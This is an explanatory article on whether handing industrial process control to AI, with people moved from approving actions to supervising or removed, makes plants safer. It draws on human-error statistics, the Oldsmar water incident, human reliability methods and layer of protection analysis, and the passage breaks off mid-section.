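# Does removing humans from the loop make AI-run industrial control systems safer?

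## What does it mean to take people out of the control loop?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and screens that runs a physical process, such as power generation, water treatment or chemical production. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Automation has handled most minute-by-minute control in industrial plants for decades. More recently, some companies have let artificial intelligence adjust the process directly, while operators watch instead of making the decisions.

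Whether taking people out of the control loop makes plants safer is disputed. Supporters argue that operators make mistakes and that attackers can deceive them or steal their access, so risk falls when routine decisions no longer pass through people. Critics respond that AI has its own failures and gives attackers new points of entry, and that operators who no longer run a plant lose the ability to rescue it. The answer depends largely on what exactly is removed when people are taken out of the loop, and one small process can illustrate the possibilities.

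### One tank and its controls

In a factory that draws water from a tank at an uneven rate, a controller might keep the level at 3 metres by adjusting a valve on the refill pipe. A sensor measures the level, and the controller compares the reading with its setpoint, the value it has to hold, and works out how far to open the valve. The valve moves, the level changes, and the sensor sends a new reading. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result feeds back into the next action. The September 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security from the US standards institute NIST contrasts it with an open loop, which follows fixed settings whatever the result, and with manual mode, in which people do all the controlling.

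The calculation inside the controller is usually short. Write *e* for the error, the setpoint minus the measured level. Then:

valve opening = A × *e* + B × (the sum of past *e*) + C × (the rate at which *e* is changing)

The first term opens the valve further as the water level falls. On its own, it would leave the level a little low whenever the factory draws water steadily, because the valve stays open only while some error remains. The second term, the sum of past errors, corrects this. The last term reacts to how fast the level is changing, before the change is large. An engineer picks the constants A, B and C, and can later explain any movement of the valve by looking at the three terms.

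Such a controller may be a programmable logic controller (PLC), which runs one machine or unit, or part of a distributed control system (DCS), which runs a whole plant. From the operator screen (HMI), an operator can see the level, change the setpoint, or switch to manual operation and position the valve directly. From the engineer's workstation, an engineer can rewrite the controller's program and so change how it responds to the setpoint. That is one reason why NIST recommends leaving the physical key on a PLC in its "run" position except while someone is programming it.

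The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from all this. If the water reaches 4 metres, its own sensor, logic unit and valve shut the pipe, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Because the SIS is independent, it should keep working when the controller has a fault. Designers used to keep the two physically apart, with no network link. According to NIST, some modern designs let them communicate so that the ordinary controls can receive information from the safety system.

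A float valve refills a toilet cistern without anyone watching it, and this kind of automatic control is older than electronics. NIST notes that in smaller installations, PLCs often run a process with "minimal human involvement". People may be unable to match the speed and regularity that many processes demand, with loops that repeat every few milliseconds. In this narrow sense, people left the loop long ago. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the change from steam engines to self-driving vehicles and conclude that automation turned people from direct operators into supervisors rather than replacing them.

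Supervisors still choose setpoints, which is hard when each one trades energy against product quality. They respond to alarms, and they start the plant up and shut it down, when temperatures and flows are far from the values for which engineers tuned the loops. They also deal with events that nobody planned for. If the level sensor sticks at 3 metres while the factory draws less water, the controller detects no error and leaves the valve where it was, and the tank fills. A person who walks past and sees the water near the rim has information that the controller lacks. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a paper on using AI to recover from faults, observes that many process plants still depend heavily on operators' expertise in unforeseen conditions. Although NIST remarks on how slow humans are, it calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations.

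### Trained controllers and language-model agents

Much of the AI already in plants only predicts or advises, for example by flagging a pump that is likely to fail. Two newer kinds can act on the process.

An AI controller is a trained model that sets valves or setpoints directly. Developers often build one by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions in a simulated plant, receives a score for each result, and changes its behaviour until the scores are high. This training produces a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into control moves. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced in October 2025 that several such controllers were directly running acid gas removal, which strips corrosive gases out of natural gas, at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa calls them agents, but they were built with a reinforcement-learning algorithm and are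 unrelated to chatbots.

This kind of policy can handle many interacting variables at once, where the three-term formula handles one. However, nobody can read the reason for a valve movement from the policy as they can from the formula. *From Detection to Action* lists limited ability to generalise across different systems among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning, so a policy generally has to be trained again for a new plant. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* credits the Fadhili controllers with adapting to situations outside their training, but those situations were new disturbances in one unit.

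An AI agent now usually means a system built on a large language model that reads plant data, plans, and issues or requests actions. Its main attraction for fault recovery is that it needs no large dataset from the particular plant. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how an engineer would set one up by putting the plant's standard operating procedures into a written prompt, which serves as the specification. The engineer can then change the agent's behaviour by editing the text, without understanding the underlying code. The same design leaves repetitive, deterministic work to PLCs. This makes sense because developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs, which would make a valve controller hard to test.

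What an AI system can affect depends partly on where it sits in a plant's networks. Engineers commonly describe these networks with the Purdue model, which stacks them in levels from the physical equipment up to the head office. In joint guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used the model to sort the uses of AI and urged owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop.

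| Purdue level | What sits there | In the tank example | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Level sensor, inlet valve | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that holds 3 metres | Small pre-trained models, e.g. for spotting anomalies or balancing loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator screen | Early warning of equipment trouble |
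| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Database of past levels and flows | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Orders and water bills | Language models and agents, often on exported data |

Firewalls separate the levels. NIST advises rules that allow connections only between adjacent levels, so that an office computer at Level 4 cannot send anything directly to a controller at Level 1. A language model working on exported data in the business network would therefore have to get through the levels in between before it could move a valve.

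AI is moving closer to direct control of industrial equipment. The framework in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins* puts "manager" agents at the level that schedules production, roughly Level 3, and "operator" agents one level below, where they issue commands to equipment functions. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* describes a commercial tool that uses language models on top of a plant's distributed control system (DCS). In pilots at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead and left the response to the operators. Another Honeywell product, Experion Cognition, has "AI-powered agents" that act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations (Honeywell, 2026). Honeywell demonstrated it live at a Borouge International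 petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi.

### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, classify the relations between AI and its human overseers into four modes. They base the scheme on standards and earlier literature rather than trials, so it provides terms and some reasoned advice but does not establish which mode leads to the fewest accidents.

With a human *in the loop*, the AI proposes actions and a person must approve them before they take effect. The chemical company Evonik works this way at a column that separates 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of similar molecules. Engineers simulated more than a million operating states and trained fast models on the results. The models recommend settings on a dashboard within seconds, and the operator decides whether to use them. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%. Sharma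 and Pursiainen reserve this mode for high-consequence decisions such as restoring service after a failure, whereas Evonik uses it to save energy. Human approval can also be temporary. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the company is developing a way to transfer the models' results to the control system automatically.

With a human *on the loop*, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. Fadhili fits this description best. The controllers there adjust the process without asking, and Yokogawa has connected them to the existing DCS with the plant's safety functions intact. Operators report far fewer manual interventions, which implies they still make some. The same algorithm had earlier run a distillation column for ENEOS Materials in Japan. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this mode for steady operation, where someone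 must be able to overrule an AI that misreads a physical anomaly.

A system with the human *out of the loop* acts without routine supervision, within limits engineers set beforehand. The paper's example is balancing the load on a power grid in milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to help. The tank's level controller also works this way, without any AI.

A human *in command* sets the goals, the safety limits and the conditions under which the AI must hand a decision to a person. Sharma and Pursiainen have crises in mind, such as a large blackout in which people would decide which districts should get power back first and the AI would work within that order. This mode is more a layer above the others than an alternative to them, since the AI may still act minute by minute with or without human approval.

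A single plant can use several modes at once or switch between them. The boundary between in and on the loop is sharp, because an action either waits for approval or does not. The boundary between on and out of the loop is less clear. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed, and adds that an overseer must have both the understanding to recognise trouble and the means to act on it. An operator who lacks either is only nominally on the loop.

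### Three things that "removing the human" can mean

The modes describe who makes decisions more than who remains on site, and arguments about safety often confuse the two. It is better to distinguish three changes.

A company can hand *routine adjustments* over from people to software, which then moves the valve or picks the setpoint from minute to minute. Ordinary controllers took over this work for valves generations ago, and AI controllers extend it to choices that used to need an experienced operator, such as how hard to run a column when the feed changes.

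Taking people out of the loop can mean removing *approval*, so that an AI's action takes effect before anyone has agreed to it. Evonik would take this step if it let the automatic transfer run without a sign-off. The same operators could sit in the same room with the same power to override, but they would now be correcting actions already under way. Gaube and colleagues call this part of an overseer's work error detection, which means noticing that the system's behaviour is inadequate and deciding whether to override it. A plant that drops approval can still keep a slower kind of oversight, which they distinguish from the real-time kind, in which developers study the system's behaviour over many tasks and retrain or redesign it.

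Taking people out of the loop can also mean removing those who could take over, the people with the access, knowledge and practice to run the plant when the AI or the equipment fails. The plant then loses what Gaube and colleagues call handover, which they note requires enough awareness of the situation to transfer control safely. A company may do this on purpose, by cutting a shift, or gradually. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the product should widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced staff run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, as long-serving operators retire. This is a benefit while the system works, but when it stops, the operator on duty may never have run the plant without it.

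None of these changes necessarily leads to the next. A grid can balance its load automatically and still have a fully staffed control room, and a plant that requires human approval for every action can have many operators who no longer know how to work without the software's recommendations. Evidence that software holds a temperature more steadily than a person does supports automating routine adjustments, but it has little bearing on whether to eliminate the night shift.

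### Risk, accidents and attacks

Engineers usually measure the risk of an accident as its frequency multiplied by its consequence. An upset is a departure from normal operation that could lead to an accident if nothing corrects it. It becomes an accident only if it gets past all the protection layers, which are independent safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tank's level control fails once in ten years, the safety system misses one failure in a hundred, and a nearby operator misses one in ten. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in ten thousand years. If an overflow costs $2 million, the risk is $200 a year.

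If a better controller halves the number of upsets and the company removes the operator, the expected overflow frequency becomes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year, or once in two thousand years. The plant has half as many upsets but five times as many overflows, at an average cost of $1,000 a year. Removing the operator could instead reduce overflows if, for example, operators caused most of the upsets and seldom caught one. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. An operator who watches only a screen fed by the same stuck sensor as the controller adds almost no protection.

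Attackers deliberately break that assumption. Accidents begin with a fault or a mistake, and two sound safeguards are unlikely to fail in the same hour by chance, but an attacker looks for a way to make both fail together and chooses when to do it. NIST therefore warns that the redundancy built into control systems may not be a sufficient defence against a malicious attack. The joint guidance uses "safety" when discussing physical harm to people and property and "security" for the protection of information and the systems that hold it, although a security failure in a control system can quickly cause physical harm. Past failure records give a rough rate for worn valves but a much poorer one for attacks, because attackers change their methods when defences change.

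Sharma and Pursiainen similarly divide the weaknesses of AI systems in physical equipment into internal ones, such as failing sensors and software defects, and external ones, including hostile interference. They add a mixed class, in which outside pressure exploits or speeds up an internal weakness. In the tank example, an intruder could leave the controller alone and wait for the level sensor to stick.

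## How much industrial risk comes from human error?

The case for automating routine decisions rests on the assumption that people cause a large share of problems in plants. Published estimates of that share include 7%, a third and 52%. They differ mainly because they count different people and kinds of event. The higher estimates come from cybersecurity studies, which are more likely to capture a stolen password than an operator opening the wrong valve.

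### Security surveys and incident databases

The SANS Institute, a US company that trains security staff, surveys industrial security professionals every year. Christopher (2025) analysed 330 responses in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*. In the previous year, 22% of respondents had suffered a cybersecurity incident in their control systems. Half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, 41% malicious code, 38% ransomware (software that locks a victim's computers until a ransom is paid), and 33% "insider misuse or error".

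Only the last figure bears on human error, and it rests on few cases. About 73 respondents had an incident, so a third of them is about 24. Even if those 73 were a random sample of the industry, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. They probably weren't a random sample, since the four most common job titles in the survey were all security jobs.

The label also covers both sabotage by an angry employee and honest mistakes. Respondents could give one incident several labels, which is why the percentages add up to more than 240%. For example, if a clerk falls for a fake email and gives away a password, and a criminal gang uses it to install ransomware, that single incident could count as external access, malicious code, ransomware and insider error. The 33% therefore doesn't show that a third of incidents would disappear if people made no mistakes.

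The 2026 survey was larger, and 34% of its 696 practitioners reported an incident (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, 2026). *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) lists ransomware and compromised logins shared between office IT and OT as the most common types, at 31% each. Sharing a login across both networks is a human decision, but it is usually made by someone who sets up accounts and may never have operated plant equipment.

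A higher figure comes from Kaspersky's *Man-made disaster* (2019), which attributed 52% of incidents in industrial networks to employee errors or unintentional actions. It used a survey of 282 organisations by the consultancy ARC Advisory Group. According to Menze's *The State of Industrial Cybersecurity* (2019), 32% of respondents worked in OT or engineering, 33% in IT or IT security, and 30% in other departments. Some 41% of the companies reported no incident in the past year, so at most about 166 had one to attribute. Kaspersky has an interest in the result because it sells both industrial security products and staff training, and the figure is too old to describe plants today. Supporters of automation can still use one finding from Menze's interviews, that security managers had noticed employees returning to dangerous habits six to nine months after a successful training course.

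Case records don't rely on respondents' opinions. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, commissioned the research firm Cyentia Institute to study 122 OT incidents from 1982 to 2022, drawn from a database that insurers use. The resulting report, *Anatomy of 100+ Cybersecurity Incidents in Industrial Operations*, found that more than 80% of the attackers came from outside. Insiders played an "indirect" role in more than a third of cases, mainly as victims of phishing, deceptive messages that persuade people to open a harmful file or reveal a password. The company's press release, *New Research Finds Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure on the Rise* (2023), gives that share as about 33%.

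The study also found that 84% of the incidents began in IT systems. So the typical insider who let an attacker in was probably reading email at an office computer, and would have opened the same attachment whether a person or an AI was adjusting the process. The sample also leans towards attacks that made the news. State-affiliated groups were behind nearly 60% of these incidents, compared with just over 1% in Cyentia's other research, and the report says its data should be used only "directionally".

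Broader definitions can change the answer completely. In ISAGCA's *More Than 17 Million Control System Cyber Incidents are Hidden in Plain Sight*, Joe Weiss, a control-system engineer who has collected cases since 2000, counts more than 17 million such incidents since the 1980s and calls most of them malicious. His count includes the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers installed software in each vehicle that recognised a laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. That one decision by executives probably accounts for most of the 17 million.

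At the other extreme, a response team at the security company Dragos had no insider cases, although its staff kept hearing that companies rank insiders among their top concerns. Energy Central's *How can Dragos not have OT insider incidents in their OT CERT?* (2026) argues that unintentional incidents are insider threats too. By that definition every control room mistake counts, while a team that counts only deliberate acts may accurately report none.

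### How accident investigators assign causes

BARPI, a French government office, records industrial accidents in a database called ARIA and publishes studies of particular industries. Its *Centres de tri, transit, regroupement de déchets non dangereux* (2025) examines fires at sites that sort and store non-hazardous waste. It attributes 7% of the fires to errors during human interventions, especially "hot work" such as welding, which can throw sparks. It attributes another 30% to a loss of control over the process, for example when equipment or waste overheated, 25% to outside forces such as hot weather and wind, and 7% to malicious acts.

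A waste depot is a poor model for a refinery, so the 7% should not be applied to refineries. The method behind the figure is more useful. BARPI's investigators separate the disturbance, meaning what went wrong on the day, from the root causes that allowed it. BARPI's *Accidentologie des automatismes industriels* (2020), a study of accidents involving industrial automation, covers disturbances first, then root causes. If a worker leaves a drain valve open, the open valve is the disturbance. The root causes might be a checklist that omits the valve and a shift with too few people to check it.

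Root causes are much harder to establish. BARPI learned them in only 15% of events at the waste sites, and more than 90% of those involved the organisation. The usual problems were poorly organised checks, risks that nobody had identified, and a bad choice of equipment or process. In its *Inventaire incidents accidents technologiques de 2023* (2024), BARPI says one accident shows that human error is a consequence of factors such as training and workload, rather than a cause.

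That goes too far if the question is what automation would prevent, since software that closes the drain valve every time prevents the spill, however bad the checklist was. But BARPI's findings suggest a limit to the benefit, because the managers who chose unsuitable equipment and organised the checks badly would also choose the AI and organise the checks on it.

The share of accidents attributed to human error also depends on how often other things fail. A plant might have ten accidents a year, five from human error and five from faulty equipment. If better equipment halves the accidents from faulty equipment to 2.5 a year, the human share rises from 50% to 67%, even though people make as many mistakes as before. A high share may therefore mean that operators are careless or that the equipment is very reliable.

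### The Oldsmar water plant

Even one well-investigated event can be difficult to classify. On 5 February 2021, an employee at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reportedly saw someone log in remotely at about 8 a.m. and ignored it, because colleagues often connected that way. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that at about 1:30 p.m. an employee watched someone use the operator screen to raise the level of sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,000. The plant adds lye to control acidity, but the new level was dangerous. The employee changed it back.

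Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced an intrusion and blamed "a bad actor". ProPublica reported that the mayor told the city council, "We were breached, there's no question". Officials said the public had never been in danger. According to KPBS (2021), they said that pH alarms would have sounded and that the water would have taken a day or more to reach customers. Oldsmar became a standard example in Washington of why water utilities needed better cybersecurity.

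Al Braithwaite, who was city manager at the time and stood beside the sheriff at the press conference, gave a different account in 2023. He called the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes. According to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then told his superiors. Braithwaite thought this was probably the same person officials had praised for catching the change.

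WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had raised the possibility of a mistake early on. In its explanation, an operator who wants to change 100 to 110 types "110" over the first digit, forgets to delete the two zeros that follow, and gets 11000.

The FBI has been more cautious about Oldsmar than some of the headlines. It told CyberScoop that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, and Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) quotes it as finding no evidence of a cyberattack. ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* attributes a stronger view to the bureau, that an employee was the likely cause. The sheriff's office said at about the same time that the case was still open. A mistake now looks more likely than an attack because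 a four-month investigation found no intruder, but nobody has published proof of either.

A researcher classifying the event in 2021 would have recorded it as an external attack, while one classifying it in 2023 might record it as insider error or leave it out of a list of cyber incidents altogether. If Braithwaite is right, the same employee should also be counted as both the cause of the upset and the safeguard that ended it. Which version is true affects the statistics, but a controller that refused to accept 11,000 parts per million would have stopped either an intruder or a careless typist.

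### Which errors would automation remove?

If a plant hands its routine adjustments to an AI controller and changes nothing else, some errors disappear because operators no longer make those adjustments. Others appear in the work of the people who set up the AI, and many continue as before.

| Error | Who usually makes it | Effect of automating routine adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyping a setpoint, or reacting late to a slow drift | Operator | Mostly removed |
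| Choosing a poor target for the process | Operator, process engineer | Moved to whoever sets the AI's goals and limits |
| Misconfiguring a controller or firewall | Engineer, contractor | Left alone, with the AI's own settings and connections added |
| Opening a malicious attachment | Office staff | Left alone |
| Sharing passwords or postponing software updates | IT staff, engineers, vendors | Left alone |
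| Granting access to a caller with a familiar voice | Operator, supervisor | Left alone |
| Careless welding, or refitting a valve badly | Maintenance crew | Left alone |

Much of what the security surveys record belongs in the lower rows. Security Magazine, summarising Kaspersky's 2019 findings, lists the most common weaknesses in industrial control systems as misconfiguration (34.7%), known vulnerabilities and missing updates (26.7%), and identity and access problems (12.9%). These are weaknesses, not incidents, so the figures don't show how often each one caused harm. But engineers, administrators and suppliers create these weaknesses, and none of them is a decision about how to run the process.

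Human errors can become more serious when they move from operating a plant to configuring its AI controller. A mistyped setpoint affects one tank until somebody notices it, while a wrong limit in an AI controller's settings can distort thousands of adjustments before anyone reviews them. Engineers can also misjudge whether an AI system they have connected can send commands. A SANS survey on AI threats, described in Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), found that 26% of AI deployments already in operation could write data or commands back to control systems, and that respondents did not know whether another 26% could. Such a system often combines one company's AI platform, another's cloud and a third's control equipment, and none of the three companies documents whether the combination can send commands.

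Telephone approvals show why some human errors would remain even if AI ran the process. Plants often approve field changes or after-hours remote access once someone recognises the caller's voice. In the same survey, one in five respondents had come across attackers using deepfakes, such as cloned voices, to deceive site staff. An AI that keeps a column at the right temperature does not prevent this deception. The plant could stop operators from granting access, but someone would then have to design and run another way to let in a contractor at 2 a.m.

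None of the studies measures what share of incidents belongs in the table's top row. In the 2025 SANS sample, that share is at most the 33% for insiders, which also includes sabotage and mistakes by everyone else on site. This limit applies only to cybersecurity incidents. Security teams seldom hear about ordinary operating slips, so a security survey could overstate how much automating decisions would reduce cybersecurity incidents and still miss most of the benefit to the plant.

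### Human error probability

Reliability engineers calculate a task's human error probability by dividing the number of times people get it wrong by the number of times they try it. If operators start the wrong pump in 2 of 2,000 attempts, the probability is 2 ÷ 2,000 = 0.001. Incident records alone are not enough to calculate this, because they leave out the 1,998 correct starts.

The best-known estimates of human error probability come from the nuclear industry. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a method called THERP, which breaks a task into steps and assigns each one a probability of error. In 2005, David Gertman and colleagues produced a simpler method, SPAR-H, for the same regulator. It starts with one error probability for actions and one for diagnosis, then multiplies them by factors for conditions such as stress, training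 and available time.

| Task | Probability of error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Routine action under normal conditions | 0.001 | SPAR-H |
| Diagnosis with adequate time | 0.01 | SPAR-H |
| Diagnosis with barely adequate time | 0.1 | SPAR-H |
| Diagnosis within 10 minutes of an abnormal event | 0.1 | THERP |
| Diagnosis within 20 minutes | 0.01 | THERP |
| Diagnosis within 30 minutes | 0.001 | THERP |

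THERP puts the crew's probability of failure within the first minute at 1, so how fast a process gets out of hand matters a great deal. The tank example earlier assumed that a nearby operator misses one overflow in ten. That is about right for someone with ten minutes to work out what is happening, but much too low for someone with two.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Swain and Guttmann used some data from simulators and industrial work, but they relied heavily on expert judgement, especially for diagnosis. Their uncertainty range for the probability of failing to diagnose a problem within ten minutes runs from 0.01 to 1, a factor of ten either side of their estimate. The values also describe trained crews in nuclear control rooms, who follow written procedures and rehearse emergencies, so a night shift at a small water works may do worse.

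Adding a second operator reduces errors less than multiplying the two error rates suggests, because the operators look at the same screens and talk to each other. If each misdiagnoses a fault once in a hundred times, both would be wrong once in ten thousand times if their errors were independent. When the two depend heavily on each other, THERP puts the second operator's chance of failing after the first has failed at about one half, so both fail about once in two hundred times.

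An operator who makes ten routine setpoint changes a day, with a 0.001 chance of error each time, will get about four of the year's 3,650 changes wrong. Most of these errors will do little harm, but software that makes the changes itself will not mistype any of them. Operators diagnose faults under pressure less often and far less reliably. If they do so twice a year with barely enough time, and the chance of failure is 0.1 each time, they will fail once every five years on average, when the plant is already in trouble.

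Under SPAR-H, having little relevant experience or training multiplies an operator's probability of a failed diagnosis by ten, but of a failed action by only three. Barely adequate time to diagnose a fault adds another factor of ten, which raises the base probability of a failed diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1 for an inexperienced operator.

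## How could automating routine decisions lower the risk?

The argument for automation is that software can do much of an operator's work more reliably. It doesn't mistype setpoints or get tired, and it can respond before a fault spreads. If fewer people need to send commands, a plant can also close some of the accounts and remote connections that attackers use.

### Who makes the argument

The claim that automating routine decisions lowers risk comes most often from companies that sell or use industrial AI. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* says Honeywell's agents can "help reduce process mistakes and downtime". After trials at Borouge's Ruwais site, Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* reported that the technology could cut downtime by 20% and that it improves process safety. Downtime mainly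 measures production, though. A plant may stop less often because it has fewer upsets or because its owners tolerate more of them, and only the first makes it safer.

Some operators have asked for automation. In 2016 Google began using AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres. Operators found the recommendations useful but too much work to carry out by hand, so Google let the AI control the cooling directly, within boundaries the operators set (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*). One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said this allowed finer and more frequent adjustments "while making fewer mistakes" (CFOtech, *Google reveals AI system taking charge its data centres*).

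Academic supporters put more weight on rare faults. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, argue that operators under stress rely on memory instead of the official procedure, have little practice with unusual faults, and often face them during a flood of alarms. Their experiment was limited to two small heaters on a laboratory device, which a language model controlled about as well as an ordinary controller did. Alhazmi (2026), a researcher at the chemical company SABIC, goes furthest, arguing in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* that AI can manage abnormal situations as well as routine ones without a human in the loop.

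### Fewer commands, fewer slips

Running a plant can require a surprising number of routine commands. ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. By 2022 software ran much of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves at one purification column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. This account comes from Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, the project's AI supplier.

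Adjusting two valves every 15 minutes means up to 192 adjustments a day, or about 70,000 a year. At one slip per thousand, the SPAR-H rate for a routine action, the operators would make about 70 slips a year. Most would do no harm. If an operator opens a valve too far, the level drifts, and somebody is likely to notice by the next adjustment. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, call this a revealed error. An unrevealed error, such as a valve left closed in an idle pipe, stays hidden until operators need the pipe. If one slip in 140 caused an upset, these slips would upset the column about once every two years.

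The assumed rate could easily be wrong. Bridges and Clark reproduce estimated probabilities of skipping a step in a written procedure, which range from 0.001 for a short checklist used properly to 0.05 when people ignore the procedure. A rate of 0.01 would mean 700 slips a year at the column, but well-practised operators may do better than 0.001.

An AI controller removes these slips only if it sends its own commands. For six months before ENEOS gave its AI direct control, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. They could catch a bad recommendation, but they could also mistype a good one. For small, frequent adjustments like these, this is a reason to have the human on the loop, supervising the AI, rather than in the loop, approving each command.

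### Fatigue and speed

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) estimates how much various conditions raise the likelihood of error. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and abstracts and other sources, and kept the 180 papers that met their standards of evidence.

| Condition | Error becomes more likely by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Each 24 hours of lost sleep | 1.2 |
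| Boredom | 1.4 |
| Working at about 03:00 instead of 16:00 | 2.4 |
| Distraction or interruption | Up to 4 |
| Time pressure | About 11 |
| Unfamiliar task | About 17 |

Bridges and Clark put the effect of fatigue much higher, at up to 20. Bell and Williams's figures have a clearer basis in experiments, although a study of one sleepless night may not reflect the effect of weeks of overtime before a restart. On Bell and Williams's figures, not getting tired gives software a real but fairly small advantage. Time pressure and unfamiliarity matter far more, and they occur together during rare faults. An AI that handles only routine adjustments cannot help with those faults, which is why Alhazmi's more ambitious proposal is relevant here.

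Automation could lower the risk by responding to alarms faster. Engineers normally want an operator to have at least 20 minutes to notice an alarm, work out the cause and act. In a simulated upset that Alhazmi describes, the AI's first action took effect three minutes after an alarm triggered it. Faults in a process plant can spread quickly from one unit to the next, so the 17-minute difference could matter. That speed doesn't help where somebody has to close a valve by hand, and Bridges and Clark note that some manual valves take several people more than an hour to close.

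Supporters also hope that automation can respond to intruders faster than people can. In the 2025 SANS survey, nearly half of respondents detected incidents within 24 hours, and more than 65% took action to contain them within the following day. An intruder with access to an operator screen can change a setpoint in seconds, so automatic detection could help a great deal. But that requires software that monitors the network and can cut off suspicious connections. An AI controller that holds a column's level steady does neither, and a plant can buy the security software without giving an AI control of its valves.

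### Fewer logins to steal

An attacker could change a setpoint by stealing an account that has permission to do so or by deceiving the person who holds it. If an AI makes the routine changes, the plant could make most operators' accounts view-only. An attacker who tricked an operator into revealing the password to one of these accounts could then see a tank's level but not alter it.

The benefit depends on who uses the connections. In the SANS survey, 31% of organisations kept no formal inventory of their remote access points, although half of the incidents came from outside. The connections SANS lists include suppliers' portals, remote diagnostic tools, contractors' temporary sessions and engineers' laptops. Few of these exist for routine adjustments, so a plant that automated those adjustments would still need most of them. Only 8% of respondents require someone to approve remote sessions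 in real time, a safeguard that plants could add whether or not they automate.

This part of the argument also conflicts with keeping a person on the loop. At ENEOS, operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control. That override helps when the AI fails, but anyone who steals the right login may be able to use it too. A plant can partly avoid this conflict by making the override work only from a physical switch in the control room, so that someone in another country can't trigger it with a stolen password. An intruder on site could still press the switch, or a caller could persuade the operator to press it.

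### Layer of protection analysis

Automation prevents some upsets, but it may also remove the person who would have caught others. Engineers can compare the two effects with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates to the nearest factor of ten how often an upset gets past every safeguard. The tank overflow calculation was a small example of this method.

*LOPA* (King, 2015) describes the procedure. A team defines the accident, lists the events that could start it, and estimates how often each one happens. The team then lists the protection layers and gives each a probability of failure. It can also include the probabilities of other conditions, such as leaking gas igniting. For each starting event, the team multiplies the frequency by all the probabilities, then adds up the results.

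In King's example, three causes start the sequence 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 times a year, or 0.9 times in total. Two ordinary layers fail with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, a safety instrumented function fails with a probability of 0.05, and the dangerous condition is present half the time. Multiplying these gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00045 accidents a year, or about one every 2,200 years.

A safeguard counts as a protection layer only if it is independent of the initiating event and the other layers, can stop the accident in time, and has maintenance and test records to support its assumed reliability. For an operator responding to an alarm, Bridges and Clark give a usual failure probability of 0.1, provided the available time is at least 20 minutes and long enough for the whole response. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* uses the same figure for one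 "LOPA credit".

Plants have to justify that credit by testing their operators. Bridges and Clark estimate that testing 20 operators once a year on each of 130 alarms, at ten minutes a test, would take about 430 hours, or 22 hours per operator. Teams often skip this work and enter a failure probability of 0.1 anyway. King found a case in which the alarm manual told operators only to check some valves and flows, and rated the consequence of ignoring the alarm as a small commercial loss. The accident the alarm warned of could have killed up to 16 people, and the operator had only a few minutes to prevent it. King thought a failure probability of 1.0 more reasonable, which gives no credit for the operator's response.

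Safety integrity levels (SILs) rate how much a safety instrumented system reduces risk. According to Wolters Kluwer (2017), SIL 1, 2 and 3 mean reducing risk by factors of at least 10, 100 and 1,000. A system that just meets SIL 2 therefore fails no more than once in every hundred times the plant needs it.

### Operator, AI or both

LOPA can compare three ways of running the same process. Let:

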